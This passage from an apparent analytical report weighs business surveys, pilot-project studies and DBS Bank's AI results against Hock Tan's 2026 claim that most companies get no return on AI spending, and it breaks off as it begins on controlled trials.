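Hock Tan's claim that companies are wasting money is easiest to defend when no decision depends on an experiment's result. If a company gives everyone an AI account and would renew the contract whatever happened, the experiment has no value as information. The money is then wasted unless the work people do with the accounts or the skills they pick up are worth the cost.

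An experiment that will inform a decision is still wasteful if its likely gains, including the value of the lessons, are smaller than its cost. Those gains should be judged by the odds the company could have estimated beforehand, because failures often look avoidable in hindsight. A reasonable experiment can become wasteful if the company keeps repeating it after early results show that the odds are worse than it thought. Spending on new processes has to meet the same test, with a deadline for the gains. Even a good experiment wastes money if the company could have run it later for much less without losing sales or useful practice in the meantime.

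Tan and Tan quote Hock Tan on the lack of returns and lessons, but not on how likely experiments are to succeed or how large the successes are. Without that information, even an exact count of the companies that gained nothing would not show how many were wrong to try.

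## What executives report in surveys

Surveys of executives are the closest thing to a count of how many companies get no return on AI. The share reporting a return ranges from a small minority to nearly all, mostly because pollsters ask different people different questions.

### Effects on operating profit

Fortune's newsletter cited an annual survey by the consulting firm McKinsey alongside Hock Tan's remarks. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries, who filled in an online questionnaire between 4 May and 8 June. Respondents ranged from chief executives to staff who managed no one, and 36% worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion. McKinsey weighted the answers by the size of each country's economy to correct for uneven response rates. Tinkoff and colleagues published the results on 25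 August, seven weeks before the Singapore panel.

When McKinsey asked people who use AI at work which effects on a list matched their experience, about 80% chose improved productivity. Only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed positively to their organisation's EBIT. Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) had put that figure at 39% a year earlier, but a two-point difference could easily be chance with samples of this size. Over the same year, the share of AI-using organisations that had reached the scaling stage rose from 38% to 44%, without a matching rise in the share of respondents reporting a positive contribution to EBIT.

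The 80% says little about returns. Someone who saves ten minutes a week could choose the same answer as someone who saves a day.

Fortune reported the 37% as an effect on EBITDA, which is EBIT before depreciation and amortisation, the yearly charges for assets losing value. A company that buys its own servers for AI records most of their cost as depreciation, which lowers EBIT but not EBITDA. An AI project could therefore raise EBITDA while EBIT stays flat, so the share of companies with a gain in EBITDA may be somewhat higher than 37%.

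The other 63% did not report a positive contribution. They may include companies where AI lowered profit or made no difference, and respondents who didn't know. Tinkoff and colleagues found that respondents who saw no effect on EBIT still reported financial gains in particular departments. Among companies using AI in supply chain management, about 41% said it had cut that department's costs in the past year. In marketing and sales, about 37% said it had raised revenue.

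Most of these gains were small, with costs falling by 10% or less and revenue rising by 5% or less. A department may also leave AI spending out of its calculation if the money comes from the IT budget. But 56% of respondents said their organisations use AI in three or more departments, which gives them more chances to gain from at least one use.

### McKinsey's high performers

McKinsey calls a respondent's organisation a high performer if the respondent attributes at least 5% of its EBIT to AI and describes the value as "significant". About 6% of respondents (92) met both conditions, the same share as in 2025.

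Nearly three-quarters of these high performers had fundamentally redesigned how work is divided and ordered to suit AI, compared with a quarter of the others. They were 3.3 times as likely as the others to plan to transform their business with AI within three years, and more than twice as likely to spend over 15% of their technology budget on it. They were also twice as likely to have a defined process for measuring AI's results.

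McKinsey presents the experience of companies with good results from AI as a lesson for everyone else, but its survey cannot show that redesigning workflows caused the profits. McKinsey selected those companies by their results and then looked at what they had in common. A profitable, well-run company has the resources to redesign its work and might have done well with AI anyway. Measurement may also explain part of the pattern, because a manager whose company doesn't track AI's effects will find it hard to attribute 5% of EBIT to AI.

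If 74% of the 92 high performers and 25% of the 1,429 others redesigned their workflows, that makes about 68 and 357 organisations. On those figures, only about 16% of the organisations that redesigned their workflows were high performers, compared with about 2% of those that did not. Redesign was associated with a much better chance of a large gain, but most organisations that tried it had not reached McKinsey's threshold. These figures are rough because they ignore the survey's weighting, and with only 92 high performers, the 74% could be off by nine points either way.

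### Sales per employee at nearly 6,000 firms

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), by economists working with central banks, is the most careful survey of ordinary firms. It surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, by adding questions to existing business surveys run by the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and Macquarie University. The American and British surveys recruit executives by telephone to confirm who they are, and do not pay them. The economists had funding from Britain's Economic and Social Research Council, the Smith Richardson Foundation and Stanford Impact Labs, none of which sells AI.

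Executives were asked how adopting AI had affected "the volume of sales per employee in your business over the past three years". They could choose no effect, or a small or large effect in either direction, with 5% dividing small from large. On average, 89% reported no effect. The figure was 91% in the United States and Germany, 89% in Britain and 79% in Australia.

Most of the remaining firms reported gains. To calculate an average, Yotzov and colleagues counted every small effect as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%. They estimated that AI had raised sales per employee by 0.29% over three years.

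The 89% includes firms that don't use AI. About 69% of the firms used it, under a definition that includes robotics and image processing as well as chatbots. If every firm that reported an effect was a user, then 11 of every 69 users, or 16%, saw some effect and 84% saw none. The 84% is a fairer comparison with Hock Tan's claim, which was about companies that spend money on AI.

Some firms had also only recently started using AI. In Britain, the share of firms using it rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% the following winter, so roughly one in seven of the British firms using AI had probably started within the year.

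A firm can earn a return on AI without any change in sales per employee. For example, a firm with 250 employees and $50 million in sales might spend $50,000 a year on AI subscriptions and save $100,000 on outside translators and designers. Its ROI would be 100%, but its sales per employee wouldn't change, and the saving would be only 0.2% of sales. The finance chief would be right to report no effect. The survey question is much better at detecting a transformed business than AI subscriptions that save more than they cost.

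The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. Americans were the most optimistic, expecting about 2.3%. Overall, 60% of the executives expected no effect, 25% expected a small gain and 12% a large one. About 3,000 American employees surveyed in December 2025 expected a gain of 0.9%.

Yotzov and colleagues argue that such forecasts deserve attention because executives have predicted their own sales and hiring well in the past. In their charts, firms that expected faster growth usually grew faster, though in one comparison, firms with forecasts 10 points higher had sales growth only about five points higher. Executives have less practice at predicting AI's effects. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had.

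Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat their survey between May and July 2026 and to add Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea. The answers behind the 89% figure date from more than eight months before Hock Tan spoke, and AI models improved considerably in that time.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found a more positive average in another survey, of 734 executives. According to their column for the Japanese research institute RIETI, most were chief financial officers of American companies, reached through The CFO Survey and panels with partners such as Nasdaq and Duke University. An earlier version of the study, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, reported gains in labour productivity that were largest in finance and high-skill services.

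The average gain can be positive even when most firms gain nothing, as Yotzov's data show. Baslandze and colleagues also found a "productivity paradox", which they think probably reflects a delay before the extra revenue arrives, much as the J-curve theory predicts. They describe adoption at most firms as "widespread but shallow" and say it consists mainly of subscriptions. Hock Tan called companies' uses of AI "subtle".

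### Revenue, costs and "value"

In January 2026 the accounting and consulting firm PwC published the result closest to Hock Tan's claim, from a survey of 4,454 business leaders. NTD's *Majority of CEOs Not Seeing Financial Benefit From AI Deployment* (2026) reports that 56% of chief executives said AI had neither raised their companies' revenue nor lowered their costs, and 12% said it had done both. According to a summary on the health technology site Telecare Aware, 30% reported higher revenue, 26% lower costs and 22% higher costs.

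In all, 44% of chief executives reported at least one of the two gains (30% + 26% − 12%). That group may include companies that earned no return, such as one whose revenue rose by $1 million while its AI bill rose by $2 million. Still, PwC asked about both ways AI can pay, and a majority of chief executives reported neither.

Deloitte, which also sells consulting, asked more questions. Its press release of 29 October, *Enterprise AI Enters an ROI Reckoning* (2026), reports that 81% of the companies surveyed make and carry out decisions faster with AI. A much smaller share, 28%, reported revenue gains from AI, according to the findings page of *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, which is based on 3,500 senior leaders worldwide. The figure was 20% in the January edition (Deloitte, 2026), which was based on more than 3,000 leaders directly involved in their companies' AI projects.

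The eight-point rise is too large to be sampling error, although a change in who answered could explain some of it. The rise suggests that returns were spreading during 2026, but McKinsey's flat EBIT figure does not. The 72% who reported no revenue gain may include many companies that use AI only to cut costs.

The share of executives who report success with AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) found that 76% of 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries and territories said AI was delivering meaningful business value, up 12 points from the previous quarter. Only 7% of the same leaders said their organisation had reached an established return on investment, according to PPC Land's *KPMG finds 49% cut AI agent rollouts when costs outran value*.

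Both answers can be honest. If a bank's staff find documents faster, its managers can say the bank has gained something of value without knowing how much it is worth. To establish an ROI, they would first have to put a price on the time saved. People can quote the 7% to support Hock Tan's claim or the 76% to dispute it.

EY's American survey of July 2026 is at the optimistic extreme. *The AI cost reckoning* (Abdein, 2026), a briefing that summarises the survey, reports that 98% of 534 senior leaders had seen a positive ROI from AI. This second-hand figure needs caution, particularly since the same percentage of another group in the survey was rethinking its approach because of token costs. Even if the figure is correct, the respondents worked for organisations already investing in AI, and "positive" could describe the best project in the company.

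According to TechSpot, the advisory firm Teneo surveyed more than 350 executives in October and November 2025, all at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, and found that fewer than half of current AI projects had delivered a return. The share of companies with at least one successful project could be higher. If each project had a 40% chance of paying off, independently of the others, about 92% of companies with five projects would have at least one success.

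Deloitte surveyed more than 660 technology executives for a separate 2026 study. According to BriefGlance's summary, *AI Ambition Stalled by Operational Inertia, Deloitte Study Finds*, 42% of organisations reported low or no ROI. Because that figure combines the two groups, at most 42% reported no return at all.

### No return and no measured return

Many companies have never calculated their ROI on AI, so they would struggle to answer a question about it accurately. The consultancy Cynozure found that under two-fifths of AI leaders express AI's effects in money, according to *CEOs stung by surprise costs begin scaling back AI initiatives* on the trade site Consultancy.uk.

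Even companies that try to measure the return on AI find it hard. Deloitte's *AI ROI* quotes an energy and industrial executive who could get only "a ballpark estimate" because AI arrived together with reorganised teams and other efficiency programmes. The report's 2025 survey covered 1,854 executives in Europe and the Middle East, and just 10% of those already using AI agents reported a significant return on investment from them. Agents take longer to install than simpler tools and change more of the work around them, which makes their effect harder to isolate.

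Suppose that 40 out of 100 companies put a money value on what AI does for them, and 20 of those find a positive return. A survey could truthfully report that only 20% of companies can show a return. The share that have one could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the other 60 companies gained, to 80%, if all of them did. Applying the success rate of the 40 to all 100 would give 50%, but that may be too high, because companies that measure carefully may also choose their projects more carefully.

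Missing measurements can hide losses as well as gains. KPMG's *Quarterly AI Pulse Survey* (2026) polled 204 leaders of American organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue between 28 April and 25 May. Only 26% said the operating costs of their AI systems were fully visible. According to Deloitte, 71% of organisations track their total spending on running AI models, but only 44% track the cost per unit of use. A company that counts the hours an AI tool saves but omits some of its token costs, or the hours staff spend correcting its output, will report a better return than it gets.

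EY's survey may contain many such companies. The technology news site TechInformed reports in *Token costs change how companies spend on AI, EY finds* that about 65% of leaders said their organisations actively monitored token use and had clear spending guardrails. If Abdein's 98% is right and describes the same group, at least a third of the organisations reported a positive ROI but lacked one or both of these controls.

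If a company gets a return from AI but hasn't measured it, that return still counts against the claim that most companies get none. But a company that has never looked for a return also "cannot find" one, and the surveys strongly support Hock Tan's words in that looser sense.

### Who answers and who pays for the survey

Consulting firms mostly survey the people and companies that use AI most. For its January edition, Deloitte questioned leaders directly involved in AI projects. Respondents to KPMG's global survey expected their organisations to spend an average of $188 million on AI over the next 12 months, more than most companies earn in a year. People who run large AI programmes know more about them than outsiders do, but they are also judging their own work.

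Yotzov and colleagues' sample is much closer to a cross-section of firms. The median company in the British sample has about 250 employees. The American, British and German results give more weight to firms with more staff, so the 89% is not a simple share of firms. Larger firms are more likely to use AI, so counting every firm equally might show an even higher share with no effect. Whether "most companies" means most firms or the firms where most people work could matter more for surveys with closer results, like PwC's.

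McKinsey, Deloitte, KPMG, EY and PwC all sell advice about AI. It would suit them badly if nobody could profit from AI or if everyone already did. The most useful result for them is that most companies are struggling while a few succeed by doing things that consultants help with. McKinsey's report on high performers fits that description closely, and Deloitte's findings page goes straight on to "six moves" for turning AI into business value.

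The consultants' interest in selling their services is a reason to distrust their advice more than their low figures. The economists, who had no consulting to sell, found an effect from AI at even fewer companies than McKinsey did. The consultants' high figures deserve more suspicion, because both the consulting firm and the executives it surveys may prefer them.

### Which figures support "most companies"

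The table gives the share of respondents who did *not* report each kind of gain.

| Survey | Gain not reported | Share | Does it support "most companies get no return"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Any effect on sales per employee | 89% | Yes for productivity, but small returns would not show up |
| PwC, from NTD | Higher revenue or lower costs | 56% | Yes, by a narrow margin |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Positive contribution to EBIT | 63% | Yes for company profit, but not for single projects |
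| Deloitte | Higher revenue | 72% | Partly, because it omits cost savings |
| KPMG, from PPC Land | Established ROI | 93% | Only in the sense that most cannot prove a return |
| KPMG | Meaningful business value | 24% | No, though "value" need not mean money |
| Deloitte technology study, from BriefGlance | ROI above "low" | 42% | No |
| EY, from Abdein | Positive ROI | 2% | No, but the sample is of AI investors |

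By early 2026, AI had not noticeably changed productivity or profit at most companies, according to the survey with the most representative sample. McKinsey's survey also supports this conclusion. It is a narrower claim than Hock Tan's, and the one with the strongest evidence.

PwC's 56% is the best figure in Tan's favour for returns in the ordinary sense. It was at least nine months old when he spoke, and a fall of seven points would make it a minority. A change of that size is quite possible, since Deloitte's revenue figure moved by eight points between its January and October editions. On this evidence, "most companies" was a reasonable guess in October, but to say it confidently Tan would have needed a newer survey with PwC's question and Yotzov's sample.

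### Token costs and what companies learn from them

Surveys about AI bills are relevant to the rest of Hock Tan's complaint, that companies spend tokens and learn nothing. McWilliams (2026) announced in *EY Survey*, a press release of 28 July, that most senior leaders were reconsidering their approach because of token costs. According to TechInformed, over 80% of respondents to the survey said their organisations were concerned about token use and its costs, and 98% of those using token-based tools said the costs had made them rethink some part of their approach.

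McKinsey's figure looks much lower, with about 20% of respondents saying that operating costs, including tokens, had constrained their organisation's use of AI. But limiting use because of costs is a bigger step than worrying about them, which is common. High performers were about three times as likely as others to say costs had constrained their use of coding agents, which may be because they use the agents more. Reaching a spending limit is therefore not evidence that the spending was useless.

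In its overview of the survey, EY makes a criticism rather like Hock Tan's, warning that employees could be "burning through entire quarterly budgets duplicating software that no one will maintain". Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) found that most organisations would take at least several working days to halt AI spending that went over its limit. Among the large American organisations in KPMG's survey, 66% had dashboards for monitoring AI costs, but only 36% had usage or token budgets.

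Still, a company that changes its plans after seeing the bill has learned something from the spending. PPC Land reports that in KPMG's global survey, nearly half of the organisations had narrowed, delayed or paused their use of AI agents after operating costs began to exceed the value produced. These organisations compared cost with value and acted on the result, as the value of information requires, so they hardly resemble a child who leaves the arcade knowing nothing. Only 7% of leaders could point to an established return, yet far more could identify a bad use of AI, perhaps because a large loss is easier to notice than a modest gain.

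About half of McKinsey's respondents said AI had helped them develop new skills. Among organisations using AI, the share still at the experimenting stage fell from 32% in 2025 to 22% in 2026. About a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build the functions itself with AI coding tools. A company is unlikely to make that decision sensibly without some experience of the tools.

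These survey answers don't show how much companies learned, or whether it was worth the money. A company can move from experimenting to scaling because its trial went well or because its competitors are scaling, and getting better at writing prompts may not help it choose better projects. Spending plans are also ambiguous. In McKinsey's survey, 60% expected their organisations to invest more in AI over the next year, although only 37% could point to any contribution to profit. Some of those companies may have learned where the returns will come from, while others may just be spending more without knowing.

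## Pilot projects that stalled and companies that report returns

The record of a single project can show what a company tried, what it gained and the evidence for that gain, whereas an executive answering a survey has to sum up all of the company's work with AI in one answer. The best-known study of such projects is also the source of the most quoted figure in support of Hock Tan's claim, that 95% of organisations get "zero return" from generative AI.

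### Where the 95% comes from

The number comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to PPC Land's *MIT reveals 95% of GenAI initiatives fail*, the researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and examined more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. The report came out in July 2025, 15 months before the Singapore panel, so it describes what companies did with much weaker models.

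MIT NANDA followed organisations through the stages of adopting an AI tool built for a specific task, either in-house or by a vendor. About 60% evaluated such a tool, 20% ran a pilot and 5% put one into production. MIT NANDA uses the 95% figure both for organisations that get no return and for pilots that have no measurable effect on profit, though neither is quite what the researchers counted.

Out of every 100 organisations, 20 ran a pilot and five of those got a tool into production. The failure rate among organisations that ran a pilot was therefore 75%, which is still poor but well below the 95% reached by also counting the 80 that never ran one. A company that looked at a demonstration and declined to buy has hardly wasted its money.

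The 5% also leaves out general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which nearly 40% of organisations had deployed. MIT NANDA excluded them because they mainly make individuals more productive and do little for profit. Yet it counted a custom tool as a success if users or executives had noticed a marked and sustained effect on productivity, profit or both. A law firm that paid $20 a month for a chatbot and saved twice that in a lawyer's time could therefore be among the 95% with "zero return".

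This definition of success relies on what people said in interviews and doesn't specify how large a "marked" effect is or how long a "sustained" one must last. MIT NANDA acknowledges that organisations defined success differently and that it may not have observed them for long enough. Large companies typically needed nine months or more to get from a pilot to full use, so a company that started its pilot in January 2025 would still have been working on it when the report came out.

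The sample is also small. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations in the interviews, that is two or three organisations. Three successes in a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 16%, and the interview sample wasn't random because it included only people who agreed to an interview about AI.

Some of the report's other numbers are hard to reconcile with the 5%. Tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built in-house about 33%. If those are success rates, the overall rate must be between 33% and 67%, well above 5%. They may instead be shares of all deployments, which is how MIT NANDA labels nearly the same numbers later in the report. The report also puts the share of AI budgets going to sales and marketing at 50% in one place and 70% in another.

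The researchers also had a stake in the explanation. They blame the failures mainly on software that doesn't remember feedback or adapt to a company's work, and this strengthens the case for the AI agents they recommend, which do both. NANDA is also the name of a framework for connecting such agents, and the report lists it among the technologies that will determine which vendors succeed.

The "learning gap" MIT NANDA describes is a fault in software, so it doesn't support Hock Tan's claim that companies learn nothing. Some of the interviews are evidence against his claim. One corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but she kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting because she could steer it. She also found that ChatGPT didn't retain her clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes, so she wouldn't trust it with a high-stakes contract. The firm probably lost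 money on the tool, but the lawyer now knows which work suits a chatbot and what a better product would have to do. The firm can benefit from that knowledge if it consults her before buying another tool.

### How many pilots reach regular use

*State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), from the technology research and advisory firm ISG, found that 31% of the AI uses it studied had reached full production, close to MIT NANDA's one in four and double the share in 2024. Companies had already chosen these uses as priorities, so the rate for all the ideas they tried would probably be lower. The doubling suggests that many pilots that look stalled in one year are merely unfinished.

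ISG found that only one in four initiatives was achieving the return on growth that its company had expected. That is a harder test than Hock Tan's, because a project expected to return 50% that returns 20% has missed its target but still made money.

The rates vary greatly with what researchers count. S&P Global (2025) reported that by late 2024, 60% of organisations investing in AI had implemented generative AI, which can include an ordinary chatbot. That figure and the 44% that Tinkoff and colleagues found at the scaling stage in 2026 both count organisations rather than pilots, so a company that scaled one pilot and dropped 19 counts the same as one that scaled all 20.

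Figures on abandoned projects are just as hard to interpret. Some of the organisations in KPMG's global survey that cut back on AI agents may have dropped a useless agent, while others may have postponed a promising one until prices fall. Neither decision shows that the original experiment was a mistake, since cheap pilots can be worth running even when most fail.

Most pilots of custom tools in 2025 had not reached regular use. That makes Hock Tan's impression easy to understand, especially if he heard about projects from the people who ran them. But it doesn't show how many companies had at least one pilot that paid off.

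### The S$1 billion at DBS

The moderator of Tan's panel runs DBS, South-east Asia's largest bank, which attributes about S$1 billion of "economic value" in 2025 to AI and data analytics. The figure was S$370 million in 2023, according to Forrester's *DBS Bank's Billion-Dollar AI Dream*, and S$750 million in 2024, according to The Business Times' *DBS says AI push is paying off* (2026).

DBS calculates the value of its AI with A/B tests. It offers an AI-driven service to one group of customers, withholds it from a control group and compares the results. Its *4Q25 media transcript* lists extra revenue, lower costs and avoided losses as the gains the bank counted this way.

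A control group can greatly change a company's estimate of how much an AI system earns. Suppose a bank's AI system sends 100,000 customers a suggestion to invest their spare cash, and 2,300 of them do. Among 100,000 similar customers who get no suggestion, 2,000 invest. The AI is therefore responsible for only 300 of the investments. If each investment brings in S$500 in fees, the system has earned the bank S$150,000, but without the control group the bank might have credited it with S$1.15 million.

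If the system cost S$200,000 to build and run, however, the bank would still have lost S$50,000. Tan Su Shan, the chief executive, explained the tests to analysts in February without mentioning any deduction for the cost of the AI, according to the transcript from DBS (2026). The S$1 billion is therefore best read as a benefit rather than a return. The bank's expenses ran at about S$9.3 billion a year in the first half of 2026, so AI would have to account for more than a tenth of its spending to cancel out that benefit. That seems unlikely, though DBS could settle the question by publishing the cost.

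For a bank this large, S$1 billion is substantial but not transformative. DBS's *Letter from Chairman & CEO* gives total income of S$22.9 billion and pre-tax profit of S$13.1 billion for 2025, so the AI figure equals about 4% of income or 8% of profit. Pre-tax profit rose by only 1%, or about S$130 million, while the estimated value of AI rose by S$250 million and falling interest rates worked against the bank. A shareholder could not tell from the annual accounts alone that AI had helped.

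The figure has a more serious limitation as a reply to Hock Tan, who was talking about generative AI and the tokens companies buy to use it. Tan Su Shan told the analysts that the figure came from "classic AI", meaning rules-based machine learning, and that generative AI and agents were harder to measure. DBS's best-measured return comes mostly from this older technology, which the bank had years to refine.

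### Rising fees and AI's share of them

At a press briefing on 6 August 2026, a reporter asked Tan Su Shan for DBS's AI target for the year. She had none, according to the bank's transcript (DBS, 2026), partly because of double counting. If generative AI saves a banker an hour, DBS could record the hour as a cost saving. If the banker uses that hour to win a client, DBS could also record the client's fees. Adding the two would overstate the gain, because the bank earned the fees by using the hour it had supposedly saved.

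She said the benefits would eventually appear in fee income and that some already had. CNA reported the remark in *DBS CEO says AI is beginning to contribute to fee income growth* (2026). Fee income rose 25% from a year earlier to S$1.46 billion in the second quarter, with wealth management fees up 42%.

It is unclear how much of this came from AI. On a call with analysts the same day, Tan Su Shan named four things that drive wealth management fees: the markets, the number of customers and the money they bring, sales of additional products, and AI. She also said that equities led the growth in the first half, when volatile markets and new share listings helped the bank (DBS, 2026). DBS gave no comparison between bankers or customers with AI and those without. A tenth of the increase in fees would be about S$29 million in the quarter, but the bank's explanation doesn't show whether AI's share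 was a tenth, a half or almost nothing.

She made a stronger claim about treasury customer sales, the income from products such as currency hedges and investments linked to shares. These sales rose 33%, which she said "demonstrates that AI is working". But the finance chief, Chng Sok Hui, told analysts that part of the growth came from the mix of products sold. DBS books income from its own investment products as treasury sales and income from other firms' products as fees, and it happened to sell more of its own that quarter.

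Xinhua's *Singapore's largest bank DBS Q3 net profit down 5 pct* (2026) reported that DBS's third-quarter net profit fell 5% because of lower trading income in weak equity markets. Market conditions can change a bank's quarterly results whether or not its AI projects work, so a good quarter for fees is weak evidence that AI is producing returns.

### "AI lipstick" and a redesigned loan process

On the day of the panel, Tan Su Shan warned against "AI lipstick", meaning AI that a company adds to its work without changing how the work is done. AsiaOne's *'AI lipstick' won't work* (2026) quotes her as saying that this "might help marginally" but that companies have to rethink their workflows to get the full benefit.

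Her diagnosis is more hopeful than Hock Tan's. Both saw companies getting little from AI, but in her account the remedy is known. Her diagnosis also fits McKinsey's finding that high performers were much more likely than other companies to have redesigned their workflows.

One of DBS's redesigned processes is the credit memo, the document in which a banker asks for approval to lend to a company. The Business Times' *CEO Tan Shu Shan on how agentic AI is transforming the bank* describes the old process. A relationship manager, the banker who looks after the client, read market and industry reports, went through the company's accounts, met the customer and wrote the memo. With AI agents, the work runs roughly as follows:

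1. The agents collect information from annual reports, industry research and the bank's own records.
2. They analyse it and write a first draft of the memo.
3. The relationship manager and a credit risk manager use the agents for further research and correct the draft, adding what they know about the client and its industry.
4. A credit manager reviews the memo and makes the final decision.

In the new process, the relationship manager starts from a draft and spends their time on judgement. With AI lipstick, the manager would still do all the reading and perhaps ask a chatbot to tidy the prose.

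DBS tested the system with 150 employees before extending it to regular use by about 1,500, according to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*. The bank says credit memos and related work can take up as much as 40% of a relationship manager's time, and it aims to cut that by at least 30%. A 30% cut would save nearly five hours in a 40-hour week for a banker who spends 40% of the time on this work.

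The 30% is a target, though, and DBS still has to turn any saved hours into more business or lower staff costs. Its bankers have to check the drafts carefully, because a single bad loan could cost more than many saved hours are worth.

DBS completed nine such redesigns in 2025, against a target of six, according to its *CEO reflections*. By August 2026 it had picked 12 processes in which to start measuring the effect of agents. It also uses plenty of AI in the way Tan Su Shan criticised. Seven in ten employees use generative AI tools for tasks such as research, writing and translation. She calls this part of the strategy "inch deep, mile wide", but defends it as a way for everyone to save time and learn. The bank has not put a value on this use, so it is in much the same position as the companies Hock Tan described, although it has measured gains elsewhere.

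### Gains in hours, dollars and usage

Time savings are the most common successes companies report and among the hardest to compare. Tan Nai Lun reported in *DBS targets S$1 trillion in AUM by 2030* (2026) that DBS had cut the time it takes to profile the source of a wealthy client's money by 20%. Bank of Singapore claims a much larger saving on a similar job, with an AI tool that cut the time for a source-of-wealth report from ten days to one hour, according to its announcement in Finextra's *Bank of Singapore deploys agentic AI tool*.

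Counting eight-hour days, that is a cut of almost 99%. The ten days probably included time when the report was waiting for someone to work on it, and DBS may have timed a longer process that includes more than writing. These differences are a likelier explanation for the gap than Bank of Singapore being five times as good at using AI. Neither figure gives the bankers' working hours before and after, which are needed to calculate the return.

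DBS also gained 20% more new clients among the very wealthy after it sped up these checks. New clients are more directly tied to revenue than saved hours are. But rich people were moving money to Singapore for many other reasons, and DBS was expanding its wealth business at the same time.

AI suppliers often report usage instead of returns. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) cites the Spanish bank BBVA, which regularly uses more than 4,000 custom versions of ChatGPT, as an example. Repeated use suggests that employees find them helpful. But a supplier can count messages without knowing whether any of them made the customer money, and Hock Tan was complaining about heavy use with no known return.

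Of these sources, MIT NANDA reports the clearest savings outside banking, although it doesn't name the companies. The most successful organisations in its study saved $2 million to $10 million a year by replacing outside firms that handled customer service and documents, and some cut their spending on creative agencies by 30%. These savings are easier to verify than saved hours because the company stops paying an outside firm, whereas it still pays its employees for the hours they save.

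| Case | Reported result | Kind of gain | Comparison | AI's cost deducted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS, "classic AI" in 2025 | S$1 billion | Revenue, lower costs and avoided losses | Control groups | Not stated |
| DBS, fees in second quarter of 2026 | Up 25%, AI's share unknown | Revenue | Previous year | No |
| DBS, credit memos | Target of at least 30% less time | Time | None given | No |
| Bank of Singapore, wealth reports | From ten days to one hour | Time | Before and after | No |
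| BBVA, from OpenAI | Over 4,000 custom chatbots in use | None, only usage | None | No |
| Best companies in MIT NANDA | $2 million to $10 million a year | Lower costs | Earlier outside spending | Not stated |

Only the case in the first row has a control group. None of the results is clearly net of what the AI cost, so none of these cases strictly reports an ROI. The savings on outside firms and DBS's S$1 billion are large enough that the return was probably positive. The time savings may or may not have been worth more than the AI cost.

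### A project that DBS gave up

DBS has also had an AI project fail. In 2014 it experimented with IBM's Watson, an AI system meant to process financial data and produce investment advice for wealthy clients. Watson was right only about 80% of the time, and The Business Times reported that the project "did not pan out".

Tan Su Shan told this story to explain why the bank tolerates failure and wants staff to "learn by doing". The S$1 billion came a decade later from different technology, so Watson deserves little credit for it. The bank's habit of measuring results is a more likely explanation. In 2016 it introduced a system for tracking the value of its digital projects. Computer Weekly's *DBS rewires operating models for AI reasoning era* says the bank developed the system with McKinsey. DBS now says that it funds only AI projects with proven results and corrects those that fall short.

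DBS's in-house chatbot, DBS-GPT, is a more recent example. Tan Su Shan admitted it was "not so good" when the bank launched it in July 2025, but by February 2026 it had improved and more than 60% of staff were using it very actively. A review in its first month could have counted it as another failed pilot.

DBS is a clear counterexample to the arcade comparison if Hock Tan meant it literally. It has dropped a tool that didn't work, improved one that was poor and kept records it can use to tell which tools work. But it had been building up its data and digital systems for more than a decade. A company that opened its first AI accounts last year may not learn as quickly.

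### Why successes are easier to find

One well-documented case can show that a return on AI is possible, but even many such cases can't show that returns are common, because companies choose which results to publish. If 100 out of 1,000 companies earn a return, half of those publicise it, and only one in 100 of the others admits to a failure, the public will hear of 50 successes and nine failures. About 85% of the published cases will be successes, although 90% of the companies earned no return.

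A company that reports no returns from AI may still have had some. DBS says that in 2021 it was one of only two banks in the world to disclose the value of its AI and analytics. Other banks may have had similar gains without disclosing them, or may never have run the tests to measure them.

MIT NANDA avoided part of this problem by keeping its interviewees anonymous. One chief information officer told the researchers that of dozens of AI products demonstrated to him that year, "maybe one or two are genuinely useful", and a manufacturer's operations chief said AI had sped up some contracts but changed nothing fundamental. Anonymity let them say things that few executives would put in an annual report. Most of the reported failures come from unnamed companies, unlike the successes at DBS and Bank of Singapore.

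## What controlled trials of AI at work found

Companies that publish their AI results usually compare them with their own past performance, so the effect of a strong market or a good new manager can look like a return on AI. Controlled trials, such as DBS's A/B tests, avoid this by including a comparison group that doesn't have the AI. Such trials are the most direct way to test Hock Tan's remark that companies' uses of AI do not necessarily raise productivity.

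The cleanest method is random assignment, in which chance decides which workers or customers get the AI. With enough people, the two groups will be about equally skilled and busy, so any later difference is probably due to the AI. Researchers often report a 95% confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes zero, the trial hasn't clearly shown that AI made a difference.

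In a staggered rollout, some teams get the AI earlier than others. Suppose one branch gets it in March and another in June. If output per worker rises 8% between February and April at the first branch and 5% at the second, the estimated effect of AI is three percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the two branches would otherwise have grown equally fast. A company that gives AI to its most promising teams first will overestimate the effect.

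### AI agents in customer service

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent that answers customers of Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2024 Alibaba randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to use the agent and 345 to work without it for 17 days. The agent answered standard questions while a worker supervised it and took over when necessary. Workers handled all other chats themselves.

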